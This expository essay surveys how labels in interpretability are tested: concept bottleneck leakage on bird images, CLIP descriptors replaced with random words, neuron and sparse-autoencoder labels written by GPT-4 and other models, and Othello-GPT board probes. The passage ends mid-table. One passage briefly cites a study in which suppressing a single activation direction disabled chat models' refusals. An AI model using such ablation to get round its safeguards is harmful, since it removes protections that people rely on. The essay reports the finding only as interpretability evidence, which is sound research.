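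Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that leakage is possible because training a unit to predict its concept doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. They add a term to the training loss that penalizes any information in a unit beyond what its concept requires.

### Birds recognised by the head

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) traces the source of these models' accuracy on the bird photographs, starting with the concept labels. Koh and colleagues had found the original annotations noisy, so they set each concept by majority vote within a species. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them, including one photographed with its wings out of view. All photographs of a species therefore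 share the same 112 labels, and a model that recognises the species can predict every concept correctly without detecting any of them.

The voted labels agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that reported only what each annotator saw would therefore score much lower than the 97% that Koh and colleagues measured. Some of the disagreement must come from mistakes, since only one person annotated each photograph, but some comes from wings and tails that weren't visible in the photographs.

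Saralajew and colleagues then predicted the species from the original annotations alone and were right at most 37.5% of the time. Concept models commonly exceed 70%. The gap doesn't prove that these models misuse their concepts, because their scores may capture shades of colour that a yes-or-no annotation loses. To find the source of the extra accuracy, the researchers varied how much of the picture a network could use for each concept score, then predicted the species from the scores. Accuracy was 72% when the network could use the whole bird, 43% when each score had to come from a patch 33 pixels wide, and 32% and 16% with patches of 17 and 9 pixels. Small patches also made the concepts harder to recognise, so part of the fall comes from losing legitimate evidence for them.

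The 33-pixel model shows exactly which patch produced a score. The patch was near the head 80% of the time for concepts about the head, but near the body only 18% of the time for concepts about the body, where the model mostly used the head instead. The head is a good predictor of the species, and the species determines every concept under the voted labels. Training on the per-photograph annotations raised the body figure to 46%, although scores for tails and legs still almost never came from patches near those parts.

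Margeloiu and colleagues had already noticed that saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, but such maps are unreliable evidence. Blurring part of the picture is a better test because it changes the model's input. Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model by blurring the part of the picture that each concept describes. The concept's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, barely more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would have seen little sign of this.

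### Can leakage be harmless?

Few people who build a concept model can list everything that matters to the task, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is therefore necessary, and that it is harmless if it doesn't interfere with corrections. When he gave bird models only 22 concepts, an independently trained model with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model with the same 22 named units and 500 unnamed ones identified 73.3%, and its concept scores were about as accurate as the first model's.

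The hybrid's training included an extra term, the error that remains after someone corrects all the concepts. This term pushes the model to use the named units as the person correcting them would expect. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted units for each species in the hybrid and the independent model, and on average 4.3 were the same. Two training runs of the independent model shared 4.5. Without the extra term, the hybrid shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

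He also applied the term to an ordinary network that had no training on concept scores. During training he overwrote 22 of its units with the correct concept values and penalised errors in the answer. Interventions are usually used to test labels, but here they also helped make the labels accurate. The network became responsive to corrections, and the units' own activations came to track the concepts fairly well.

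This is good evidence that a leaky model can still use its named units sensibly, but weaker evidence that the names explain its answers, since the 26 extra points of accuracy do not come from the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a model without leakage does not explain the task any more fully. That seems right as long as the user knows the explanation is partial, but a list of 22 plausible concepts does not make this obvious.

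Correcting every concept is also unrealistic when there are dozens. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, shows that correcting only some of them can make the model's answer worse. In an invented example, a model adds two concept scores to get its answer. The true values are 1 and 0, but the model predicts 0 and 1, so the errors cancel and the total is still correct at 1. If a user corrects only the first score, the total becomes 2, which is wrong.

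Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can increase a model's error by any amount, even when the model is arbitrarily close to meeting the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed for harmless leakage. In their experiments, a training term based on fully corrected concepts reduced the harm once all concepts were correct, but did not reliably prevent harm when only some were. They add a second term that penalises any rise in error as corrections accumulate. With both terms, partial corrections raised error much less often and by much less.

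Language models can have named units too. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, from 2025, Chung-En Sun and colleagues place a layer of named units beside a layer of unnamed ones, and train the unnamed units not to carry information about the named concepts. Changing a named unit can then steer the text the model writes. A named unit could still carry information beyond the concept it is named for.

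### Random words in place of descriptions

If a label's meaning contributes to a model's accuracy, replacing the label with nonsense should make the model less accurate. This test makes sense for models that take the label's words as input. Renaming a symbol inside a finished program cannot test the same thing, because the program never processes the name as a word.

One such model is CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with "A photo of a waffle" and a similar phrase for every other class. Researchers improved its accuracy by asking the language model GPT-3 for descriptions, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and averaging the match over all the descriptions of a class. The descriptions also seemed to explain each decision. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced these descriptions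 with random words and strings of characters, such as "foot loud".

| Text for each class | Average accuracy on eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.34% |
| Class name and GPT-3 descriptions | 58.56% |
| Class name and random words or characters | 58.57% |
| Class name, random text and a broad category | 59.47% |
| The same, with GPT-3 descriptions added | 60.21% |

The random text produced the whole gain. With two other versions of CLIP, it scored 0.2 and 0.6 points lower than the descriptions. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to averaging over many variants of a phrase. Accuracy fell when they used only the best-matching description instead of the average, although a picture of a waffle should match at least one true description especially well. The improvement from GPT-3's descriptions is therefore not evidence that CLIP recognised the waffle by its round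 shape.

Words can still make a difference to CLIP. Every phrase kept the class name, and "waffle" presumably accounted for most of the accuracy. Adding broad categories such as "food" raised accuracy further, partly by resolving ambiguous names such as "boxer", which can mean a dog or an athlete. Roth and colleagues also did not test a bottleneck, because they added the descriptions to the class name and the answer did not have to pass through them.

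*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) ran a similar test on actual bottlenecks. It examined a method that first assigns a set of concept names to each class and then has an object detector look for them in the pictures. The researchers replaced every name with "bird" and a random word, as in "bird pizza", but kept the assignment of names to classes. In the examples they show, the model still gave the right answer using only one or two of these concepts. If the detector looks for "bird pizza" only in pictures of one species, then "bird pizza" works as a second name for that species, whatever the detector finds. The examples don't show how often this happens.

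*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) studies concept bottlenecks added to a network after training, and replaces the learned concept directions with random ones, which have no names. The learned directions were only marginally more accurate than the same number of random ones, and with enough random directions accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck. Enough directions, named or not, preserve most of the information in the original activations. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the names are right, but it isn't evidence against them either, since "blue wing" may correctly name a direction that a random one could replace.

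### River models with named stores

Hydrologists also use models with built-in labels. A conceptual river model divides a catchment into stores, often called buckets, with names such as "snow", "soil" and "groundwater". Simple equations move water from one store to the next and finally into the river. In *To bucket or not to bucket?* (2024), Eduardo Acuña Espinoza and colleagues coupled such models to a neural network that uses the weather record to adjust the equations' parameters from day to day. They trained the combination on measured streamflow in British catchments. This ties the output's label to a measured quantity, but the training target doesn't include how much water each store should hold.

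The researchers wanted to know whether such a flexible network would make the stores lose their physical meaning, so they tried three structures: a well-tested conceptual model, a single bucket, and an arrangement of stores that made no physical sense. The network could compensate for the defects of the poorer structures, and the researchers advise against choosing between such models by their streamflow predictions alone.

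An invented calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a store holding S millimetres of water releases

q = k · S

each day. If S is 50 and k is 0.1, the flow is 5. Now suppose a badly designed model has let 100 millimetres build up in the same store. With k fixed at 0.1, the flow would be 10 and the error would be obvious. A network that can choose k each day sets it to 0.05, and the flow is 5 again. The forecast is perfect and the label "100 mm of groundwater" is wrong by a factor of two.

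In a second experiment, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues checked the well-tested model against soil-moisture data not used in training. The network operated that model consistently, and the model's soil store recovered the moisture pattern. This supports the label "soil moisture" more directly than streamflow data could. The hybrids predicted streamflow no better than a neural network alone, so the researchers see their remaining advantage as access to unmeasured quantities such as soil moisture. That advantage depends on the stores representing what their names suggest, which a user in a catchment without soil data has to take partly on trust.

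### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards?

In a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for building interpretability into models. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model cannot match the model's results for every input, because an explanation that did could replace the model. She also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially where the inputs are already meaningful quantities.

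*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) supports explaining models after they are trained, specifically models that help scientists study nature. Oh argues that scientists routinely learn from simplified theories, and that an approximate explanation can be justified if its users state its limits and test it. He does not defend methods that do no better than random ones. He also compares models with human experts, whom people trust for their track record even though experts often reconstruct their reasons after the fact.

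Rudin's argument is strongest for something like a short list of rules about a patient's age and blood pressure, where records support the meaning of every input. In a concept bottleneck, anyone can follow the calculation from "blue wing" to the species, but the label describes the step from the photograph to "blue wing", which is as opaque as in any other network. The bird results also suggest that interpretability can reduce accuracy. With 22 concepts, the model that kept closely to them lost about 26 points of accuracy.

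Oh's comparison with experts does not fully support his argument. A good record is a reason to trust an expert's answers, but the studies he cites found that experts' attention often did not match the reasons they gave. Similarly, a model that identifies birds well may still have a false label on every unit. His requirement that labels be tested is more persuasive, and the evidence suggests it should also apply to built-in labels. The concept embedding model's wing scores barely changed when the wing disappeared, even though the designers had chosen the word "wing" before training.

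Built-in labels have a practical advantage in such tests. The model's designers had to collect correct values for every concept, so a tester can hold some of those values back, correct a few concepts at a time as a busy doctor would, and see whether the predictions improve. Someone who names a unit after training has to gather those values first, and may find that changing the unit alters several concepts at once.

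## Machine-written labels for language-model neurons and features

A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in all. That is too many for people to study one by one, or to collect correct values for, as the designers of a concept bottleneck do. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used a newer language model, GPT-4, to write a label for every neuron and to help score the labels.

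### How GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons

Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), who tried to improve the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe how it works:

1. Run 60,000 excerpts of text, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For one neuron, take the five excerpts with the highest activations. Show them to GPT-4 with the activation beside each token.
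3. Ask GPT-4 for a short description of what the neuron responds to. This is the label.
4. Give GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts, but not the activations. Ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the label's score.

Suppose a text has only four tokens, two of which name days, and the label is "days of the week". GPT-4 then predicts a high activation on both days.

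| | open | Monday | and | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The actual activations average 3 and the predicted ones average 5. Subtract the averages, multiply each pair of differences and add the results:

(−3)(−5) + (7)(5) + (−3)(−5) + (−1)(5) = 60

The squared differences add up to 68 for the actual activations and 100 for the predicted ones, so the score is

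60 / √(68 × 100) ≈ 0.73

The score is below 1 because the neuron barely responds to "Friday". If the text had been "open Monday and evenings", with no activation on the last word, the predictions would have matched exactly and the same label would have scored 1. A score therefore depends a good deal on which excerpts are in the test.

More than 1,000 of the labels, well under 1% of the total, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Lee and colleagues later scored new GPT-4 labels for 480 randomly chosen neurons, using GPT-3.5 to make the predictions. The average score was 0.12. GPT-3.5 is a weaker model, so Bills and colleagues' average may have been higher.

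People can find a label convincing even if it predicts little. Lee and colleagues also took neurons whose original labels had scored above 0.35 and had GPT-4 label them again with the original method. The new labels averaged only 0.23 on the prediction test. Yet when five of the researchers rated labels of this kind from 1 to 5 while looking at the neurons' recorded activations, the average rating was 4.4. A rater who sees a neuron's strongest examples beside a description that fits them is likely to accept it. Simplifying the prompt's layout helped GPT-3.5 write better labels but made no significant difference for GPT-4.

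OpenAI also pointed out that the labels describe only what activates a neuron. A neuron that activates on full stops might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The label "full stops" would be accurate in either case.

### Two tests of the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 labels picked at random from the roughly 1,700 with high scores (at least 0.8). Their first test treats a label as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the label describes and on nothing else.

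To look for cases where a label fitted but the neuron did not activate, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each into a sentence. To look for cases where the neuron activated but the label did not fit, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the label. They also checked the resulting sentences by hand. On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated the neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the label. The F1 score, a kind of average of these two figures, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored 0.

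One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class but inactive on "Thursday" in a sentence about grocery shopping. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Huang and colleagues explain how such a label can get a high score from GPT-4. The score came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label predicts is false, but only an excerpt containing "2001" can reveal this. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

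1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

so the label has about a 99.5% chance of a perfect score. Sanity checks on label scores for image classifiers exposed a similar blindness.

The second test was an intervention. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with "2024". Huang and colleagues ran the model on "The year after 2000 is", copied the activation of a supposed year neuron, and pasted it into the run about 2023. If that neuron carries the year to the output, the model should now answer "2001". They used similar tasks for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time, which together cover 27% of all the labels. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they also replaced the activations of groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels for the concept had the best scores.

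On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label changed the answer about as rarely as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. A simpler method without labels did much better on every task. It picked the neurons that were most active on the relevant words in the test sentences and least active on other words. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect. Recorded activations can help find the neurons that matter, but much of the useful information was lost when GPT-4 summarized five excerpts in a phrase.

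The intervention test is demanding because a neuron that contributes a little to the answer fails unless it changes which word the model outputs. It also tests a claim that OpenAI had not made, since OpenAI presented its labels as descriptions of what activates a neuron. But someone who wants to edit the model's stored information about years will take the label "years" as a guide to which neurons to change. Huang and colleagues reported that the labels were about as good for that purpose as picking neurons at random.

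Some labels are hard to test because it is unclear what they predict. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether mozzarella counts.

### One neuron in several text collections

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave a reason to distrust any label based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly, two years before GPT-4 labelled GPT-2's neurons. The paper examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers.

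Three collections of text, each viewed on its own, suggest clear but unrelated labels for the same language-model neuron. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and reported events, including an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

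Other neurons behaved similarly to neuron 221. The researchers examined 25 neurons and 33 random directions. Two annotators looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron or direction, and in sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which kind of set they were reading. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random sets. The neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of sentences.

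BERT gives similar numbers to sentences on similar topics, so the sentences that lie farthest in any direction tend to be close together and share a topic. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the topic of the farthest sentences differs between collections. A pattern among the strongest examples may therefore reflect how BERT groups sentences rather than the neuron's role.

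This seems to conflict with the rotation experiment on image classifiers, where random directions lost most of their names, but the two studies used different tests. Network Dissection compared active regions with marked concepts over its whole image collection, while the BERT annotators could name any pattern they noticed in ten sentences. Random directions do well on the second, easier test, so passing it is weak evidence for a label.

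Some patterns did extend further. In more than a quarter of the neuron-word pairs that the researchers formed within a single collection, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. But only 7% of the pairs showed a steady trend in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a better explainer won't produce a good short label for it. Many researchers therefore stopped labelling neurons and began to label directions in the space of activations, which they call features. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that finds candidate directions. It takes the list of activations x from one layer of the language model and tries to rebuild it from a few features:

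fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. The vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ determine when the feature is active. In a common version, training adjusts all of these to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of features, so most features are zero for any given token.

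Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activations exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with feature activations that add up to 7, or as 5 times the third direction, with a total of 5. The penalty is lower for the third direction, although that direction corresponds to neither neuron. The autoencoder can have more features than the layer has neurons, so two concepts that share a neuron may end up with separate features.

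The autoencoder is trained without concept labels. It learns directions that are useful for rebuilding activations, and someone still has to find out what each one stands for. This also takes many more labels than before. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for two Google models, would need tens of millions.

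The cost of machine-written labels has fallen quickly. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Much of the saving comes from easier tests, in which the scoring model only has to pick out the passages where the feature is active, rather than predict an activation for every token.

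EleutherAI notes that the older scoring method favours labels that are too broad, such as "the word stop" for a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Labels based on only the strongest examples tend to be too narrow, as they were for image classifiers, and EleutherAI got better labels by sampling examples from the whole range of activations. Even so, when it asked a model to write ten sentences that should activate a feature according to its label, none of the ten activated the feature for a significant fraction of the labels.

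Features of an untrained network can also get good scores. Heap and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to language models with random weights and found that the labels scored about as well as labels for the trained versions. They concluded that a high average score does not show that the model learned the features, and they recommended random networks as a routine comparison. The models were from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 wrote the labels (Feldhus and Kopf 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*).

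The result is plausible because a network with random weights still turns different words into different activations. A feature can therefore be active on "Monday" and little else, which makes the label "Monday" true. But the label describes the input text, and no training was needed to make it true. This doesn't refute any particular label for a trained model, but evidence for learned concepts has to come from something an untrained network would be unlikely to do, such as responding in the same way to an English sentence and its Russian translation.

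### The same meaning in three languages

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, looked for that kind of evidence and then checked whether the labels matched it. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a simple program can convert one into the other without loss. The two versions of a sentence therefore have the same meaning, wording and grammar.

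Karne took 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations and used them in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 reworded each sentence. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English rewordings, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian, and corrected the rest. Karne ran the original and reworded sentences through Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, and used public sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features per layer to see which features were active on the last token of each text.

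Karne first asked whether texts with the same meaning activate the same features. To measure the overlap between two texts' active features, Karne used intersection over union (IoU), which Network Dissection applied to pixels.

| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Only the alphabet (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Only the wording (English) | 0.63 |
| The language, but not the alphabet (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
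| Language, alphabet and wording (English and reworded Russian) | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | 0.13 |

At one middle layer, a text activated about 22 features, so an overlap of 0.39 means that two texts share about 12 features, and 0.13 means they share about 5. The English sentence and the reworded Russian one share little except their meaning, so this is good evidence that some features respond to meaning. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

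Karne then tested the labels of individual features. He selected features that were active on both the English original and the reworded Russian version of a sentence, and took their labels, written by Claude Sonnet, from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Another model removed labels that described spelling or language instead of content, which left labels such as "political leaders". If a feature responds to the content its label describes, it should also be active on the other versions of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it was inactive.

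| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian text 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as they missed reworded English. They missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian. Labels written by Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results. The gap between Serbian and English was larger in the smallest Gemma model, where features missed 54% of Serbian cases and 6% of English ones at the deepest layer tested.

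Karne points out that the comparison with English is somewhat unfair, because he selected features that were active on the English and Russian sentences. Such features will naturally tend to be active on a rewording of the same sentence. He used neither Serbian version in the selection, so the difference between the two alphabets is the more reliable result. Checking only the last token may also inflate the number of misses, since a feature could be active on the Serbian word for "skier" but inactive by the end of the sentence.

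Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. In 92% of them, the label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. For example, one feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators who did not understand some prisoners' demands. That sentence has little to do with emergency preparedness, so the label was already wrong for the English version, and the feature's failure to respond to the Serbian Cyrillic version is little evidence of how it handles that concept. Karne did the checking alone and could see which alphabet each case involved, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, many of the misses seem to reflect labels that were too narrow or mistaken, as well as features that fail to respond to a concept in Serbian.

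The features still partly worked on Serbian. They were inactive on 77–96% of unrelated sentences, compared with at most 35% of Serbian sentences with the right meaning. The order of the results also fits how much text in each language a model probably saw in training. In a large public archive of web pages, English is the main language of 40–45% of pages, Russian of 6–7%, and Serbian, mostly in the Latin alphabet, of less than 0.3%. Karne doesn't claim to have shown that this is the cause.

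Someone who uses labels to monitor a model can't tell from the label "deception" whether the feature works in one language or in fifty. Karne suggests taking the examples used to write a label from several languages, and expects the same problem with newer methods that describe a whole activation in sentences.

### Labels for what a feature does to the output

All the labels so far describe the text that activates a feature. EleutherAI found a feature in a Pythia model that cannot be labeled this way. It was active on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation marks, and Llama could not identify a pattern in them. The researchers then gave Llama the words that the feature made more likely to come next, which were "her", "she", "herself" and "hers". The label "promotes female pronouns" fits that list.

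A language model multiplies its last activations by a matrix to give every token in its vocabulary a score. The list comes from multiplying the feature's direction dᵢ by the same matrix, which shows how much the feature directly raises or lowers each token's score. This calculation leaves out whatever later layers do with the feature, so it works best for features near the end of the model. Labels of this kind describe a supposed effect of the feature, and an intervention can test whether that effect occurs.

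Such interventions sometimes work very well. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) describes an earlier study of chat models that had learned to refuse harmful requests, in which suppressing a single direction was enough to disable the refusals. "Refusal" is therefore a well-supported label for that direction, because changing the direction changes the behaviour the label names. However, the study's researchers were looking for refusal, and their success doesn't show that the millions of labels a machine wrote without anyone checking the effect are correct.

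Munigety's own experiment shows that a feature can fit its label closely and still have little effect on the model's answers. He prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Using a sparse autoencoder, he found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one such feature lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. But when he removed fifteen of these features at once, the model still chose the right name in 98% of the prompts.

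The fifteen features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so the model probably also represented the name elsewhere. Features more exclusive to one name tended to affect the answer less (correlation −0.56). On reworded prompts and new names, the features were active in much the same pattern but affected the answer substantially less. One independent researcher did this work with a small model and sixteen names, and other tasks may give different results. Still, the findings are a reason not to rank features by how neatly they match a label.

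### A stricter language for labels

Huang and colleagues had suggested replacing English with something more like a programming language, and Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed such a language in *Semantic Regexes*. It has three basic elements. A *symbol* matches an exact string, so the symbol "color" matches only that word. A *lexeme* also matches the word's other forms, such as "colors" and "coloring". A *field* matches anything in a category, so the field "color" matches "red" and "blue". A label can chain these elements together or restrict them to a context. For example, the label for a politician's last name after a title is the field "political title" followed by the field "last name".

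The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label features of GPT-2 and Gemma models in this language and in ordinary English, and then score both sets of labels. The new labels were about as accurate as the English ones but shorter, with a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two ways of writing English labels.

The clearest gain was in consistency. When the researchers relabelled the same feature using a different sample of examples, they got an identical label 33.6% of the time with the stricter language, compared with 12.2% and 0.0% with the two English methods. Some of the difference is only wording, since English can express the same idea in many ways, but it still matters to anyone looking for duplicates among thousands of features. Even in the stricter language, about two-thirds of the repeated labels differed.

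In one study, 24 AI experts read labels and, for each, wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that should not. They did at least as well with the new structured labels as with English ones on 9 of 12 features. One feature was active on times followed by "p.m.". The English label mentioned "the 'p.m.' format", and one participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out the letters. Everyone who read the structured label included them. The researchers had chosen features for which both labels were accurate, so the study measured how well people understand accurate labels, not how often machines write them.

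A precise label can still be wrong or leave out something important. One feature was active on days of the week inside full sentences, but its label gave only the field "days of the week". Many participants wrote "Monday" on its own, which activated the feature only slightly. The wordier English label worked better. Another feature was active on famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, but its label was the field "musician", which wrongly implies that "guitarist" would activate it strongly. Running "guitarist" through the model reveals the mistake, whereas a label like "words related to music" is too vague to settle whether "guitarist" should count.

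## Relabelling the board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small language model whose vocabulary consists of moves in the board game Othello. Two groups of researchers studied the same trained model but labelled its activations differently. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built the model and, in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for black and white discs. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) looked for "my disc" and "your disc" instead, and could then recover the board almost without error using a much simpler method.

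Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Black moves first. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A player who has no such move misses a turn.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with eight layers. It takes in a list of moves and predicts the next one. Each move is one of 60 tokens, which name the squares where a player can put a disc. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, and never gave it a board, the rules or the colour of any disc. On new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A copy trained without any game that opened on C5 still made an illegal top prediction only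 0.02% of the time, so the model had not simply memorised games.

### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues used probes to find out whether the model keeps track of the board. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Here, each probe learned to predict the state of one square from x, the 512 activations after a given layer. An ordinary Othello program computed the correct state from the moves. The network's weights stayed fixed while the probe was trained.

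A linear probe gives each possible label a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and picks the label with the highest score:

scores = W·x

A nonlinear probe puts a layer of hidden units in between, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum cannot:

scores = W₁·max(0, W₂·x)

Li and colleagues labelled each square "black", "white" or "empty". Their linear probes got at least 20.4% of the squares wrong at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong. They concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

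### Editing one disc

A probe's success is only a correlation, so the researchers also edited the board that the probe read and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. For example, a game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which flips D5 to black, and white plays C4, which flips D4 to white. White now holds C4, D4 and E4, black holds C5, D5 and E5, and black can legally play any square from B3 to F3. If D5 were white, only C3 and E3 would be legal, so after an edit that turns D5 white, the model should predict only those two moves.

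An experimenter runs the model on "C5, C4", changes its activations until the probe reads D5 as white, and lets the model finish its calculation. If the model uses what the probe reads, its two most likely moves should now be C3 and E3. If they are B3 and C3 instead, that counts as two errors, one for including B3 and one for leaving out E3.

Li and colleagues made each edit by gradient descent, a series of small adjustments that moved the probe's output towards the desired one. They repeated this at several layers, because later layers would otherwise draw on unedited information. They tried 1,000 edits that led to boards reachable in play and 1,000 that led to unreachable boards. After the edits, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors for the first group and 0.06 for the second, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 for the unedited predictions. Errors always come in pairs with this counting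 method, so an average of 0.12 means that at most 6% of the edits led to any error. The second group is especially good evidence, since the model could not have seen such boards in training.

### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda and colleagues used the same weights but relabelled each disc from the point of view of the player about to move. In the short game, that player is white after C5 and black after C4.

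| Square | After black plays C5 | After white plays C4 |
|---|---|---|
| E5 | black, "yours" | black, "mine" |
| E4 | white, "mine" | white, "yours" |
| D4 | black, "yours" | white, "yours" |
| C4 | empty | white, "yours" |

The disc on E5 is black in both positions, but its label changes from "yours" to "mine" because the turn has passed to black. White captures the disc on D4, yet that square is labelled "yours" before and after the move. Labelling squares by colour therefore groups positions differently from labelling them "mine" or "yours".

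This can explain why the linear probes for colour failed. Suppose the activations contain a number m, which is 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and a number s, which is 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m·s = 1 and white when m·s = −1. A linear probe has to make do with

a·m + b·s + c

and wants this to be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their scores add up to 2c, so c has to be positive. The two white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their scores also add up to 2c, so c has to be negative. No linear probe can do both. A nonlinear one needs only two hidden units, because

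max(0, m + s) + max(0, −m − s)

is 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. The nonlinear probes in the first study may have been doing a conversion of this kind.

With the new labels, linear probes read the board almost perfectly, and editing became a single addition at each layer:

x′ = x + α·p

where p is the probe's direction for the desired label and α sets the size of the push. The table gives the results that Nanda and colleagues report.

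| | Black/white/empty, linear | Black/white/empty, nonlinear | Mine/yours/empty, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
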